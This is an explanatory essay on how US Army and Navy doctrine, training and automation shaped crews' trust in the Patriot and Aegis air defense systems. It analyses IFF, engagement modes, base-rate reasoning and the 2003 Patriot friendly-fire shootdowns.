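# How Army and Navy Doctrine Shaped Crews' Trust in the Patriot and Aegis Air Defense Systems

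## What do Patriot and Aegis automate, and what is left to the crew?

Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard counterpart, a combination of radar, computers and missiles. Both projects date from the late 1960s, when the Defense Department considered merging them but found a fully common system impractical, according to the naval officer Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019). Each system can detect an object in the sky, work out what it probably is and fire at it without anyone touching a control. Each has also shot down aircraft that its crew should have protected or left alone. The two systems automate mostly the same tasks, but the Army and Navy operate them differently.

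A Patriot battery has one radar and up to eight launchers with four missiles each. Its crew fights from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot battalions, this is the only part of the battery with people inside during an air battle. Of the three people there, one starts and monitors engagements, one makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft, and one handles communications. The battalion coordinates up to six batteries from a similar shelter.

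An Aegis crew is larger than a Patriot crew and works in the combat information center, the room on a warship where the crew monitors the surrounding air and sea and directs weapons. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) lists eleven air defense positions on a cruiser that protects a whole group of ships. Some crew members collect information from radar, radio and electronic sensors, others decide what each contact is, and others carry out the response.

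### One contact, from first echo to missile

The Army's 1987 Patriot manual divides an engagement into nine events, from search to the assessment of whether the missile hit. It describes a fight against aircraft because it predates the upgrades against ballistic missiles, which began in 1988.

Patriot's software steers the radar beam through the search sector and detects aircraft. Before the battle, the crew sets the lowest angle the radar will search and maps the hills that could hide a target. Operators can narrow the search during the battle, but the Army advises against it because the radar may then detect a target late or miss it. Aegis crews also prepare their radar in advance, by giving it sectors on which to concentrate. Neither radar is fully reliable. Montgomery points out that turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a ship's radar register false contacts and miss real ones.

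The computer then opens a track, a record of a detected object's position, motion and assigned identity. The battalion's computer compares it with other batteries' tracks so that one aircraft does not appear on the screens as two. Operators do little at this stage unless something is unusual. They can delete a track or help the software classify a target that is jamming the radar.

Identification is the automated task closest to judgment, and Patriot's software does it by adding up points. It compares an aircraft's location, speed, radio identification and jamming emissions with criteria that people entered beforehand. It adds points for behavior that fits the criteria for a friend and subtracts points for behavior that fits the criteria for an enemy. It then labels the aircraft a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile based on the total, which it updates every few seconds. The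 crew can choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the values. An aircraft flying the same path could therefore get different labels depending on which set the crew chose.

Operators can overrule almost any label the system assigns. Still, the Army preferred automatic identification as long as someone had set the criteria properly, because it considered the automatic method faster, more reliable and more consistent than the manual one.

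A label alone does not make the aircraft a target. The software next checks the weapons control status, an order from higher command that can cover the battery's whole area or a defined block of airspace within it:

- Under "weapons free", the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks.
- Under "weapons tight", it may automatically engage only hostile ones.
- Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically, though an operator can still fire at a hostile track by hand.

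Tracks that carry any form of the friend label are exempt throughout. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "weapons tight".

For an eligible track the computer works out which defended place it threatens and how long the crew can wait. The Army calls this figure time-to-last-launch:

time-to-last-launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile

If an aircraft could reach an airfield in 90 seconds and a missile needs 40 seconds to meet it, the crew has 50 seconds to launch. When that time runs out, only an immediate launch can intercept the aircraft before it reaches the airfield. The computer puts the aircraft in a queue, ordered mainly by the importance of the threatened place and the time left to launch, and checks the order once a second.

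The two engagement modes differ at this point. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends targets through the queue, and an operator must press a switch to engage each one. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets from the queue unless a person stops it. This can also remove the operator's judgment about when to fire. According to the 1987 manual, the computer predicts whether the target might disappear behind terrain before the missile arrives, but it does not delay an automatic launch for that reason. The Army recommended that operators use their own judgment and wait.

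After launch, an operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot, on and off, since the late 1970s. According to the 1987 manual, switching off the radar's transmissions also stops a missile, but it destroys every other missile in the air too, and the battery loses all its tracks.

### What IFF can and cannot show

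Both systems rely on identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship or battery transmits a coded radio pulse, and a transponder, a radio on the aircraft, automatically replies with a code. Calfee describes five kinds of reply, called modes. Modes 1 and 2 carry military information, such as the type of mission and the number of the individual aircraft. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode 3, which identifies them to air traffic control, and Mode C, which reports altitude. Mode 4 is an encrypted military reply that distinguishes friendly forces from everyone else.

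A valid Mode 4 reply is strong evidence of a friend, and Patriot's software changes the aircraft's label to "true friend" as soon as it receives one, even in manual mode. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft won't give one if its transponder has failed or holds the wrong code, and an airliner can't give one at all. The challenge itself can also fail, and the Patriot battalion's consoles have separate alerts for a garbled reply and for a challenge that the system could not complete within four seconds. Replies can also mislead because, as Calfee observes, a pilot can change the codes to deceive.

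*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warns officers that the IFF equipment may well be working improperly and recommends putting as many units as possible on the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

### The modes side by side

The word "doctrine" has two meanings here. In the military, it ordinarily means a service's official guidance on how to fight and use its equipment, such as the "doctrinal how-to-fight guidance" that the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) offers to officers and sergeants. On an Aegis ship, a doctrine statement is a rule that the crew enters into the computer. Montgomery describes these rules as if-then logic, in which the system treats a track in a certain way if it has a certain range,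 bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity or IFF reply. Crews write the rules before a deployment, based on what they know of the likely threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

Kahn and her co-authors match the functions of the two systems as follows.

| Function | Patriot | Aegis | The crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification mode | Manual identification | Weighs location, speed, IFF and emissions, and assigns each identity |
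| Automatic identification | Automatic identification mode | IFF doctrine statements challenge aircraft in a set area; identification doctrine statements assign identities; drop-track doctrine statements remove false tracks such as weather clutter | Sets the criteria, watches the results, corrects them |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM doctrine statements (SM for Standard Missile) pick out threatening targets and notify the crew | Must authorize firing |
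| Automatic engagement | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine statements fire at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

The match is good but slightly oversimplified. Calfee distinguishes the two weapons rules less sharply: depending on how the crew specifies them, they either prepare the missile so that a person need only press the fire button or complete the engagement themselves. Aegis ships also have a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch, separate from the software, that enables or disables the missile launchers regardless of what the doctrine statements permit.

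Aegis also lets a crew control the automation in finer detail than Patriot does. An Aegis crew writes individual rules and can activate the identification rules separately or together. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Blocks of airspace under "weapons hold" give some control, because automatic fire stops at their edges, but people usually draw them before the fight. An operator who begins to doubt one track during an engagement can intervene only in cruder ways, by changing its label, changing the status, or stopping the shot.

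### Approving a shot and supervising a machine

Engineers describe semi-automatic operation as having a human in the loop and automatic operation as having a human on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches a missile only if the operator tells it to, while in automatic mode it launches unless the operator stops it. A distracted or confused operator therefore puts the defended site at risk in semi-automatic mode and aircraft overhead at risk in automatic mode.

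Supervisory control means overseeing a mostly automated process and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hawley thinks people are very poor at it, even though it looks like the lighter job. The operator has to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do and understand the overall situation well enough to know when the computer has made a mistake. On Patriot, the operator has to catch the mistake and step in before the missile arrives.

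Even in a mode that requires an operator to approve every shot, the operator may not be making a real decision. An operator who works down the queue and presses the switch for each entry adds little more than a short delay. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

The case for automatic fire is that crews may have too little time to act. Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to direct step by step, though he criticizes Patriot's automatic mode against aircraft, where he found its rules too "brittle", meaning unable to cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. Montgomery makes a similar argument for ships that face supersonic missiles, and opens with an invented attack in which the crew sounds the alarm with less than five seconds left. The scene isn't evidence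 of how often such attacks would occur, but it does show the danger of requiring human approval when so little time remains.

### Different skies

The Army built Patriot to fight aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War its batteries have mainly defended areas on the ground against ballistic missiles. An Aegis ship guards against aircraft, missiles, surface vessels and submarines from every direction, often in peacetime, while monitoring airspace where most of the traffic may be friendly or civilian.

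The Navy's identity labels, as Calfee gives them, include "neutral", for aircraft such as airliners, and "suspect", for behavior that looks threatening but is not conclusive. The 1987 Patriot list has several kinds of friend, plus unknown and hostile, but no neutral. Aegis crews typically use identification doctrine statements to pick out airliners, whose speed and course are fairly predictable. They also have more ways than Patriot crews to find out about a doubtful contact, since they can question it by radio, warn it off, or send a fighter to look at it.

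The contrast is one of degree, because Patriot also works in what Hawley calls the cluttered and ambiguous lower part of the sky. Friendly aircraft fly there even when a battery is set up for ballistic missiles.

### Trust calibration and automation bias

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is in the current conditions. Over-trust means relying on the system more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust means ignoring or overriding it when it is right. Reliability changes with conditions. A crew that lets Patriot fire automatically at a salvo of ballistic missiles in an otherwise empty sky may be relying on it about as much as it should. An hour later, the crew could be over-trusting it with the same settings because friendly jets are returning through the same airspace.

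Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what the system does not flag, despite contrary evidence. Kahn and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as when an operator in semi-automatic mode fires at a track that the computer has mislabeled. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator in automatic mode lets a mistaken launch proceed because no warning appeared on the screen.

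A crew can over-trust a system even if no operator shows automation bias at the console. If commanders order automatic mode in airspace where the identification rules often fail, the commanders are relying on the system too much, and the operator may never see contrary evidence to disregard. A wrong shot does not by itself prove over-trust, because people who rely on an imperfect system exactly as much as it deserves will still sometimes be wrong. To judge whether a crew's trust is misplaced, one has to know how often a "hostile" label is correct in the airspace the crew is watching.

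## How much trust does an automated "hostile" label deserve?

The reliability of a "hostile" label depends on how often the system mislabels friendly aircraft and on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy one. Whether a crew should fire also depends on how much harm would come from shooting down a friendly aircraft or from letting an enemy one through.

### The mix of traffic

Suppose the system flags a track as hostile. The chance that the track really is hostile equals the number of enemies the system flags, divided by everything it flags, friendly aircraft included. This is Bayes' rule. In symbols:

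P(H | flag) = P(flag | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(flag | H) × P(H) + P(flag | F) × P(F)]

H means the track is hostile, F means it is friendly or neutral, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the base rate, the share of all tracks, flagged or not, that are hostile.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how low the base rate can be. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to a review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, which the Board rounded to "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio".

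The Board's public summary doesn't give the rate at which Patriot mislabeled friendly flights, so the error rates in the table below are assumptions. Another assumption is that the system flagged every missile.

| Assumed rate of false flags | Friendly sorties flagged | Missiles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
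| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

Even if a system correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights, more than four in five of its "hostile" labels would be wrong in this airspace. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found a similar problem in cars. They found that because collisions are rare, only a small share of warnings may be real even if the sensor is good.

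Counting sorties probably makes the task look easier than it was, because one flight could pass several batteries and each could misidentify it. The Board counted 60 Patriot fire units and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of 1 in 600,000 would have produced about four misidentifications.

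A monthly average also hides how quickly the base rate changes. In an hour without an attack, every flag would be false. But if the enemy fired three missiles in an hour while 50 friendly aircraft were overhead, a system with a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce three correct flags and, on average, 0.05 false ones, so about 98% of its flags would be right.

### When is it worth firing?

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, C_F the cost of firing on a friend and C_M the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, because it does harm only if the target is friendly. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

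p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If hitting a friend and letting an attacker through are equally bad, the crew should fire when the target is more than 50% likely to be hostile. If letting an attacker through is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, and if hitting a friend is nine times worse, it rises to 90%. This simplified formula assumes that every shot hits, that correct decisions have no downside and that the crew has to decide now.

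A crew can distrust the label and still have reason to fire. With 41 false flags for nine missiles, a flagged track is probably friendly. Firing would still do less expected harm if letting a missile through were more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That ratio is plausible for a warhead aimed at a crowded base, and the Board notes that the coalition was worried about chemical warheads. But a crew that fires for this reason should know that it will usually be firing at a friendly aircraft.

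Rules of engagement, the orders that say when and on whose authority a unit may fire, reflect a judgment about the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and the harm of letting a hostile one through, even if nobody writes down a number. *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) compares two kinds of air defense. An aircraft carrier is one extremely valuable target, so during hostilities the Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not threatening. Fighters defending a large area have more layers of defense behind them, so they can let a doubtful aircraft pass and assume that it might be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

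The threshold for a "hostile" label can be so high that no available evidence meets it. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) analyzed an identification system with four sources of information, which could produce 54 combinations of readings. The accuracy figures and the penalties for errors were invented. When 90% of aircraft were friendly, the policy with the lowest expected penalty applied the label only to combinations at least 81 times more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. The system then labeled about 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile. When 99% of aircraft were friendly, none of the 54 combinations met the threshold, so the best policy was never to label any aircraft hostile.

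In Iraq the corresponding figure was about 99.98%. Firing a Patriot could still have been justified, because a ballistic missile's speed and path can provide much stronger evidence than Ralston's hypothetical sensors, and missing a missile may do far more harm than shooting down a friendly aircraft. But the evidence had to be extremely strong. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, it had to be more than 4,500 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly flight.

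### Nine of eleven

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 82% were against real missiles. That percentage does not measure the reliability of Patriot's labels.

The figure combines two labels, however. Patriot had classified one of the friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile and the other, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The system was therefore right nine times out of ten when it applied the "ballistic missile" label, and wrong the one time it applied the "anti-radiation missile" label. One case can't establish an error rate, but the nine correct classifications gave crews no reason to trust the anti-radiation label, because recognizing anti-radiation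 missiles is a different task from recognizing ballistic ones.

The count also excludes false "hostile" labels on which a crew held fire, so it measures engagements rather than labels. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so Patriot could leave 99.995% of friendly flights unharmed and still hit a friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements.

### Counting the same evidence twice

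An operator who doubts a label will look for a second piece of evidence. How much it adds is easiest to see with odds:

new odds that the track is hostile = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the track is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the track is friendly. In Ralston's invented figures, 90% of enemies and 40% of friends fail to give a friendly IFF reply. The lack of a friendly reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which makes it weak evidence that the track is hostile.

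In the case above, 18% of flags are right. If the system ignored IFF when it assigned the label, a failure to reply would raise the probability that a flag is right to about 33%. But if the system had already required a failure to reply before assigning the label, the probability should stay at 18%. Every track with that label has failed to reply, whether it is a missile or an aircraft with a broken transponder, so the operator's check gives the same result for both. Challenging the track again might catch a momentary failure, but a dead transponder still won't reply.

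This happened with the Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for the label, and the crew's check found the same missing reply.

Reports from other units can cause the same error less visibly. Ralston warns that an identity on a shared data network may come from an earlier identification attempt with a similar sensor. Two consoles showing the same identity may then be repeating one observation. NATO's standard for combining identification data, *STANAG 4162* (2009), has a chapter on dependencies between sources.

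Independent checks are valuable even when each is mediocre. Ralston added three hypothetical sources of information: whether an aircraft kept to the agreed flight corridors, where it took off, and whether it had done anything hostile. With the system set to recognize half of all enemy aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft it mislabeled fell from about 1% to 0.2%. The improvement depends on the new sources failing for different reasons from the old ones.

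### What a delay can buy

The firing rule compares shooting now with not shooting at all, but the crew can often wait. A descending aircraft may level off or turn, and the computer may then change its label. Waiting adds little risk while a later shot would still stop a real attacker, but near the end of the time-to-last-launch it can be as dangerous as letting the attacker through.

Let r be the chance that a delay reveals a friendly aircraft as friendly, and m the added chance that the delay lets a real attacker through. Waiting and then firing if the label persists is better than firing at once when

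(1 − p) × r × C_F > p × m × C_M

As a made-up example, suppose a track is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and shooting down a friend is as bad as letting an attacker through. If waiting 20 seconds would clear 80% of friends but let through an extra 5% of attackers, it would cut the expected harm by three quarters compared with firing immediately. It would also make the label more trustworthy, since a track still labeled hostile after 20 seconds would have an 83% chance of being hostile. For ballistic missiles, waiting may clear few friends and let through many more attackers, which is the argument for firing early.

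The Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado would probably have received a different label if the crew had waited. The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than ten seconds, so it is unclear how long they could have waited.

### Skill and readiness to fire

Two crews can make different mistakes because one is better at telling friend from foe, or because one is more willing to fire. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two causes. It treats each track as producing some amount of evidence of hostility. Enemy tracks produce more on average, but some friendly tracks produce more than some enemy tracks do. The crew fires when the evidence passes a cutoff.

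Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the groups are for that observer. The criterion, c, measures where the cutoff lies. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, calculated both from the share of enemies fired on (hits) and the share of friends fired on (false alarms):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

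Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means more skill, and a lower c means more readiness to fire. Four imaginary crews show the difference.

| Crew | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 78% | 4% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Eager | 96% | 22% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| More skilled | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |

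The first three crews are equally skilled. The cautious crew fires on fewer friends than the neutral crew, but only by letting more enemies through. The more skilled crew fires on fewer friends than the neutral crew and also lets fewer enemies through.

Bryant and Smith had people play an infantry soldier who must shoot enemies and spare friends. In most rounds, a few figures had a misleading feature, such as a friend in the enemy's uniform. Participants' sensitivity, or ability to tell friend from foe, did not change significantly, but their criterion (c), which measures bias toward or against shooting, shifted slightly. The direction of that shift is uncertain because Bryant and Smith read positive values of c as eagerness to shoot, but under their formula positive values indicate caution. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*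 (2024), military personnel made similar decisions about clear and degraded camouflage patterns. Degraded patterns made them worse at telling friend from foe and more inclined to shoot.

Danger may also lower the cutoff. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that people who feel threatened need less evidence before they fire, and that gunners in exercises were more likely to call an aircraft hostile if another had just attacked them. But in the 2024 experiment, electric shocks changed neither sensitivity nor readiness to shoot. A laboratory shock is a poor substitute for a missile homing in on one's own radar, so the experiment doesn't settle whether danger lowers the cutoff in combat.

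Rules of engagement mainly change the cutoff, which is how suspicious a reading must be before a crew fires. An order to treat unknown aircraft as friendly makes a crew slower to fire but no better at recognizing aircraft. In Ralston's model, too, the sensors alone determine which readings are most suspicious, while the base rate of hostile aircraft and the harm each kind of error would do determine where to put the cutoff. A rule can help a crew tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones if it requires new evidence, for instance by sending a fighter to look. Doctrine can also have either effect, since guidance to engage early lowers the cutoff, while guidance to wait or to consult an independent source can give the crew more evidence.

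What people practice can affect both how well they distinguish threats from harmless items and how readily they call something a threat. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) taught 60 novices to search X-rays of luggage. One group practiced only on threats, another only on harmless items and a third on both. Those who had studied harmless items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than those who had studied only threats. On bags with few or no items from training, their d′, a measure of this ability, was 1.34, against 0.81. People who had practiced only on threats were also biased toward calling bags dangerous. Screening luggage differs from monitoring air traffic, but the result suggests that crews should study what friendly aircraft look like when the system mistakes them for missiles.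 The Ministry of Defence found that the training of the crew that shot down the Tornado had not focused on identifying false alarms.

How often enemies appear in practice may also matter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding from visual search that when targets become rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to recognize it changes little. The shift tends to be stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right. An air defense crew may train under the opposite conditions, with simulated attackers in most exercises and no feedback on how many friendly aircraft were nearly labeled hostile. It could then go to war requiring only as much evidence for a hostile label as suited the simulator.

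## How did the Army come to teach Patriot crews to trust the system?

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 and took it into the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Over those 19 years, its air defense units came to accept the computer's output with little question. The Army had stated a preference for automatic fire by 1987, before the 1991 Gulf War, which is usually blamed for turning early caution into overconfidence. The war did raise confidence in Patriot, but much of the later trouble came from training that taught crews little about when the computer might be wrong.

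### A mode inherited from nuclear defense

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous system of the same class, but its automatic mode was a much bigger one. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the system's engagement rules were adapted from those of Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and gave it up as part of an early arms treaty with the Soviet Union. This account of the rules' origin rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, though Hawley worked on Patriot's development studies from the late 1970s until 1984.

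People mainly decided whether Safeguard could start fighting. Once they gave permission, the computer fought most of the battle by itself. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, so a false alarm would usually waste an interceptor rather than kill a pilot, while a missed warhead could cause a nuclear explosion. Because a miss would be so much worse than a mistaken shot, even weak evidence justifies firing.

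Patriot watches lower and busier airspace, where friendly aircraft may far outnumber enemies. If a jet came home with battle damage, a dead transponder and a course outside its safe corridor, the computer might classify it as an enemy. A person who had heard about the damage over the radio could recognize the jet, but the computer could only apply criteria entered earlier. Hawley says the development studies supported the argument against using automatic mode on ordinary aircraft, because its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army included the mode anyway. Safeguard's logic was available, and a mostly automatic system might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

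### Did the Army start out cautious?

According to Hawley, the guidance that came with Patriot in 1984 was that units should not use automatic mode. He also recalls that some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to fight. In its February 1987 manual, the U.S. Army called automatic fire the "preferred engagement mode", citing the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts".

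Both accounts could be true. The 1987 manual replaced a June 1984 edition, and the Army may have changed its mind in between. Hawley may also be remembering instructions to particular units, since the manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures. Either way, the 1991 war can't have created the preference for automatic fire, because the manual had stated that preference almost four years earlier.

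In 1987 the Army was preparing for mass air attack. A Patriot battalion could have 192 missiles ready to fire, and operators who had to approve each shot might have fallen behind. The Army also expected automatic identification to free operators to deal with unusual aircraft and check the computer's labels. In the Army's example, an aircraft that the system had labeled hostile or unknown might answer on Mode 3, the code for air traffic control, and an officer might then have to relabel it a friend by hand. This division of labor is sensible if operators can recognize the unusual cases and have time to deal with them.

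The manual also described several limits on automatic fire. Crews could set an "operator override time", a period of up to 30 seconds that a target had to stay on the screen before the system could fire at it. A dash beside the countdown meant that only the override time was delaying the launch. The software requested a final IFF check just before launch. Where friendly aircraft needed the most protection, the Army recommended putting the battery's general area under "weapons hold", which turned off automatic fire there.

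The Army's written position in 1987 favored automation but made some allowance for its mistakes. The protection these safeguards gave depended on the people who set them, who were allowed to set the override time as low as zero.

### The case for speed

A delay long enough for an operator to check an aircraft's identity could use up all the time available to stop a ballistic missile. In 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 7.5 kilometers, while a missile descending at 1,500 meters per second, a round figure for illustration, covers 45 kilometers.

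Upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews first used it in combat against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Even Hawley accepts that these engagements needed more automation than semi-automatic mode provided, so in practice crews had to use automatic mode against such missiles.

The Army grew more worried about ballistic missiles after the war. In its 1997 manual, it called them "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in the regions where it expected to fight. It listed 15 countries that had deployed them and ten that it believed had stockpiles of chemical weapons. It expected enemies to aim missiles at the ports and airfields where American forces would arrive, and warned that attacks on cities could weaken public support for a war. Hesitating over a real missile could therefore lead to great harm, so commanders had good reason to train crews to act fast.

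This argument doesn't extend to aircraft. The 1997 manual undercuts the reason the Army gave in 1987 for automatic fire. It describes opponents who might be unable to mount a "massive Soviet-style air operation", and it leaves out the old threat in Europe because that threat appeared to be fading. With fewer enemy aircraft in the sky, a larger share of "hostile" labels on aircraft would be wrong. Automatic fire was therefore becoming harder to justify against aircraft, even as the case for using it against missiles grew stronger.

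By 2003 a battery could operate in an automatic mode limited to ballistic missiles, but the computer decided which tracks were ballistic missiles. If it misclassified an aircraft as one, the restriction did not protect the aircraft. Anyone who relied on this mode was therefore also relying on the computer to tell missiles from aircraft, whether or not they realized it. In this way, reliance that was justified for one kind of target could spread to others without anyone ordering it.

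### What the Scuds could and could not prove

The Army came out of the 1991 war very pleased with Patriot. According to Hawley, self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, Army boards of inquiry examined the culture of the Patriot units. In 2007, Hawley described that culture in a phrase that appears to come from the boards' classified reports: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He wrote that users also believed the system would not confuse aircraft with ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles.

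Analysts have disputed whether Patriot had earned this confidence even against Scuds. The Army at first credited it with stopping about 80% of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, then lowered the figures to 70% and 40%. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that Patriot had destroyed few warheads, if any. The Army's defenders replied that ordinary video was too slow to show what happened at the moment of interception. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Other engagements may also have succeeded, but the Army's percentages were well above what the best evidence supported.

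If Postol was right, the Army's confidence rested largely on successes that had not happened. Even if the Army was right, its success rate measured only how well Patriot hit Scuds, not how well it distinguished them from friendly jets.

Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, which was better evidence on that question. But the value of this record depends on how often batteries were in automatic mode while friendly aircraft were within range. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls that year, in which automatic mode nearly led to attacks on friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified or misidentified. Anecdotes can't show how often close calls happened, and some may have been exaggerated, but they were still a reason to investigate before relying more heavily on automatic mode.

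### The default in 2002

The Army issued a new Patriot manual in May 2002, ten months before the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues report that the "default" in the manual was to fight in the "automatic engagement mode". According to the passage they quote, once the computer labels a target a ballistic missile, the operator has few choices left and little time to make them.

That explanation is sound for real ballistic missiles, but it assumes the system has classified the target correctly, which is what a crew most needs to check. The quoted passage also doesn't show whether the Army wanted the same default against aircraft. Kahn and her co-authors make this a little less clear by contrasting automatic engagement with manual and automatic identification, because engagement and identification are separate settings.

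The change from a "preferred" mode in 1987 to a "default" mode in 2002 was small, although a default does affect behavior because a unit that wants another mode has to choose it and perhaps justify it. If crews trusted Patriot much more in 2003 than in the 1980s, the wording of the manuals probably explains only part of the change. Training, staffing and memories of the 1991 Gulf War are more likely causes.

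From about the late 1990s, official policy also required systems such as Patriot to operate under "positive human control", but this safeguard did little in practice. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined the requirement. Decision makers could say they had met it as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

### Training for the wrong part of the job

Much of the work in a Patriot battery is well suited to drill. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual warns that crews may damage the equipment if they apply electrical power in the wrong sequence. After switching a launcher to remote control, a crew has one minute to get at least 90 meters away. Crews shouldn't improvise either task, and a supervisor can easily check whether they did the steps correctly and on time.

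Hawley writes that Army units trained for the air battle as they did for packing up the battery or setting up the system, as a set of routines to master. The Army's inquiry criticized this as "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment." Drills can teach an operator to find the right switch quickly, but not much about whether to believe the system's labels, especially if those labels are always right in the exercise.

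The Army's evaluations made the problem harder to see. They focused on routine drills, and a crew could pass without showing that it could detect the computer's mistakes. Crews that did the drills well came to believe they were ready for combat, as did their commanders. Hawley borrows the term "experiosclerosis" for this tendency to mistake fluency in a routine for expertise.

Staffing made things worse because the Army's usual way of assigning people tended to put inexperienced soldiers and officers in key posts in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's equivalent shelter. Soldiers and officers in these posts would have only seconds to notice a wrong label and act on it. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army reduced both the experience level of its crews and the amount of training it gave them, but he describes these reductions only in general terms, so it is hard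 to judge how much difference they made.

Patriot's developers assumed that automation would remove many of the human errors that had troubled earlier air defense systems and would also reduce the need for training, and the reductions followed from that assumption. In 1987 the Army was already advertising Patriot as needing fewer people than comparable systems, with one radar doing the work of nine. If the computer does most of the work, keeping highly experienced people at the console seems wasteful.

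Hawley argues that as engineers added features to Patriot, the operator's job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. The easy cases no longer need a person, so the operator's skill matters only in the hard ones. This change came gradually through years of upgrades, and the Army never had to decide openly that it wanted a different kind of operator.

### Faults that crews did not hear about

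According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of the Army's own operational tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and neither crew training nor operating procedures included information about it. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including artificial intelligence and new ways to recognize aircraft that do not answer IFF.

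In the meantime, the Army assumed that operators would make up for the system's known errors, but never tested whether they could. The operators had learned to believe that the system did not make such errors. The plan for safe operation therefore depended on crews catching errors they did not expect.

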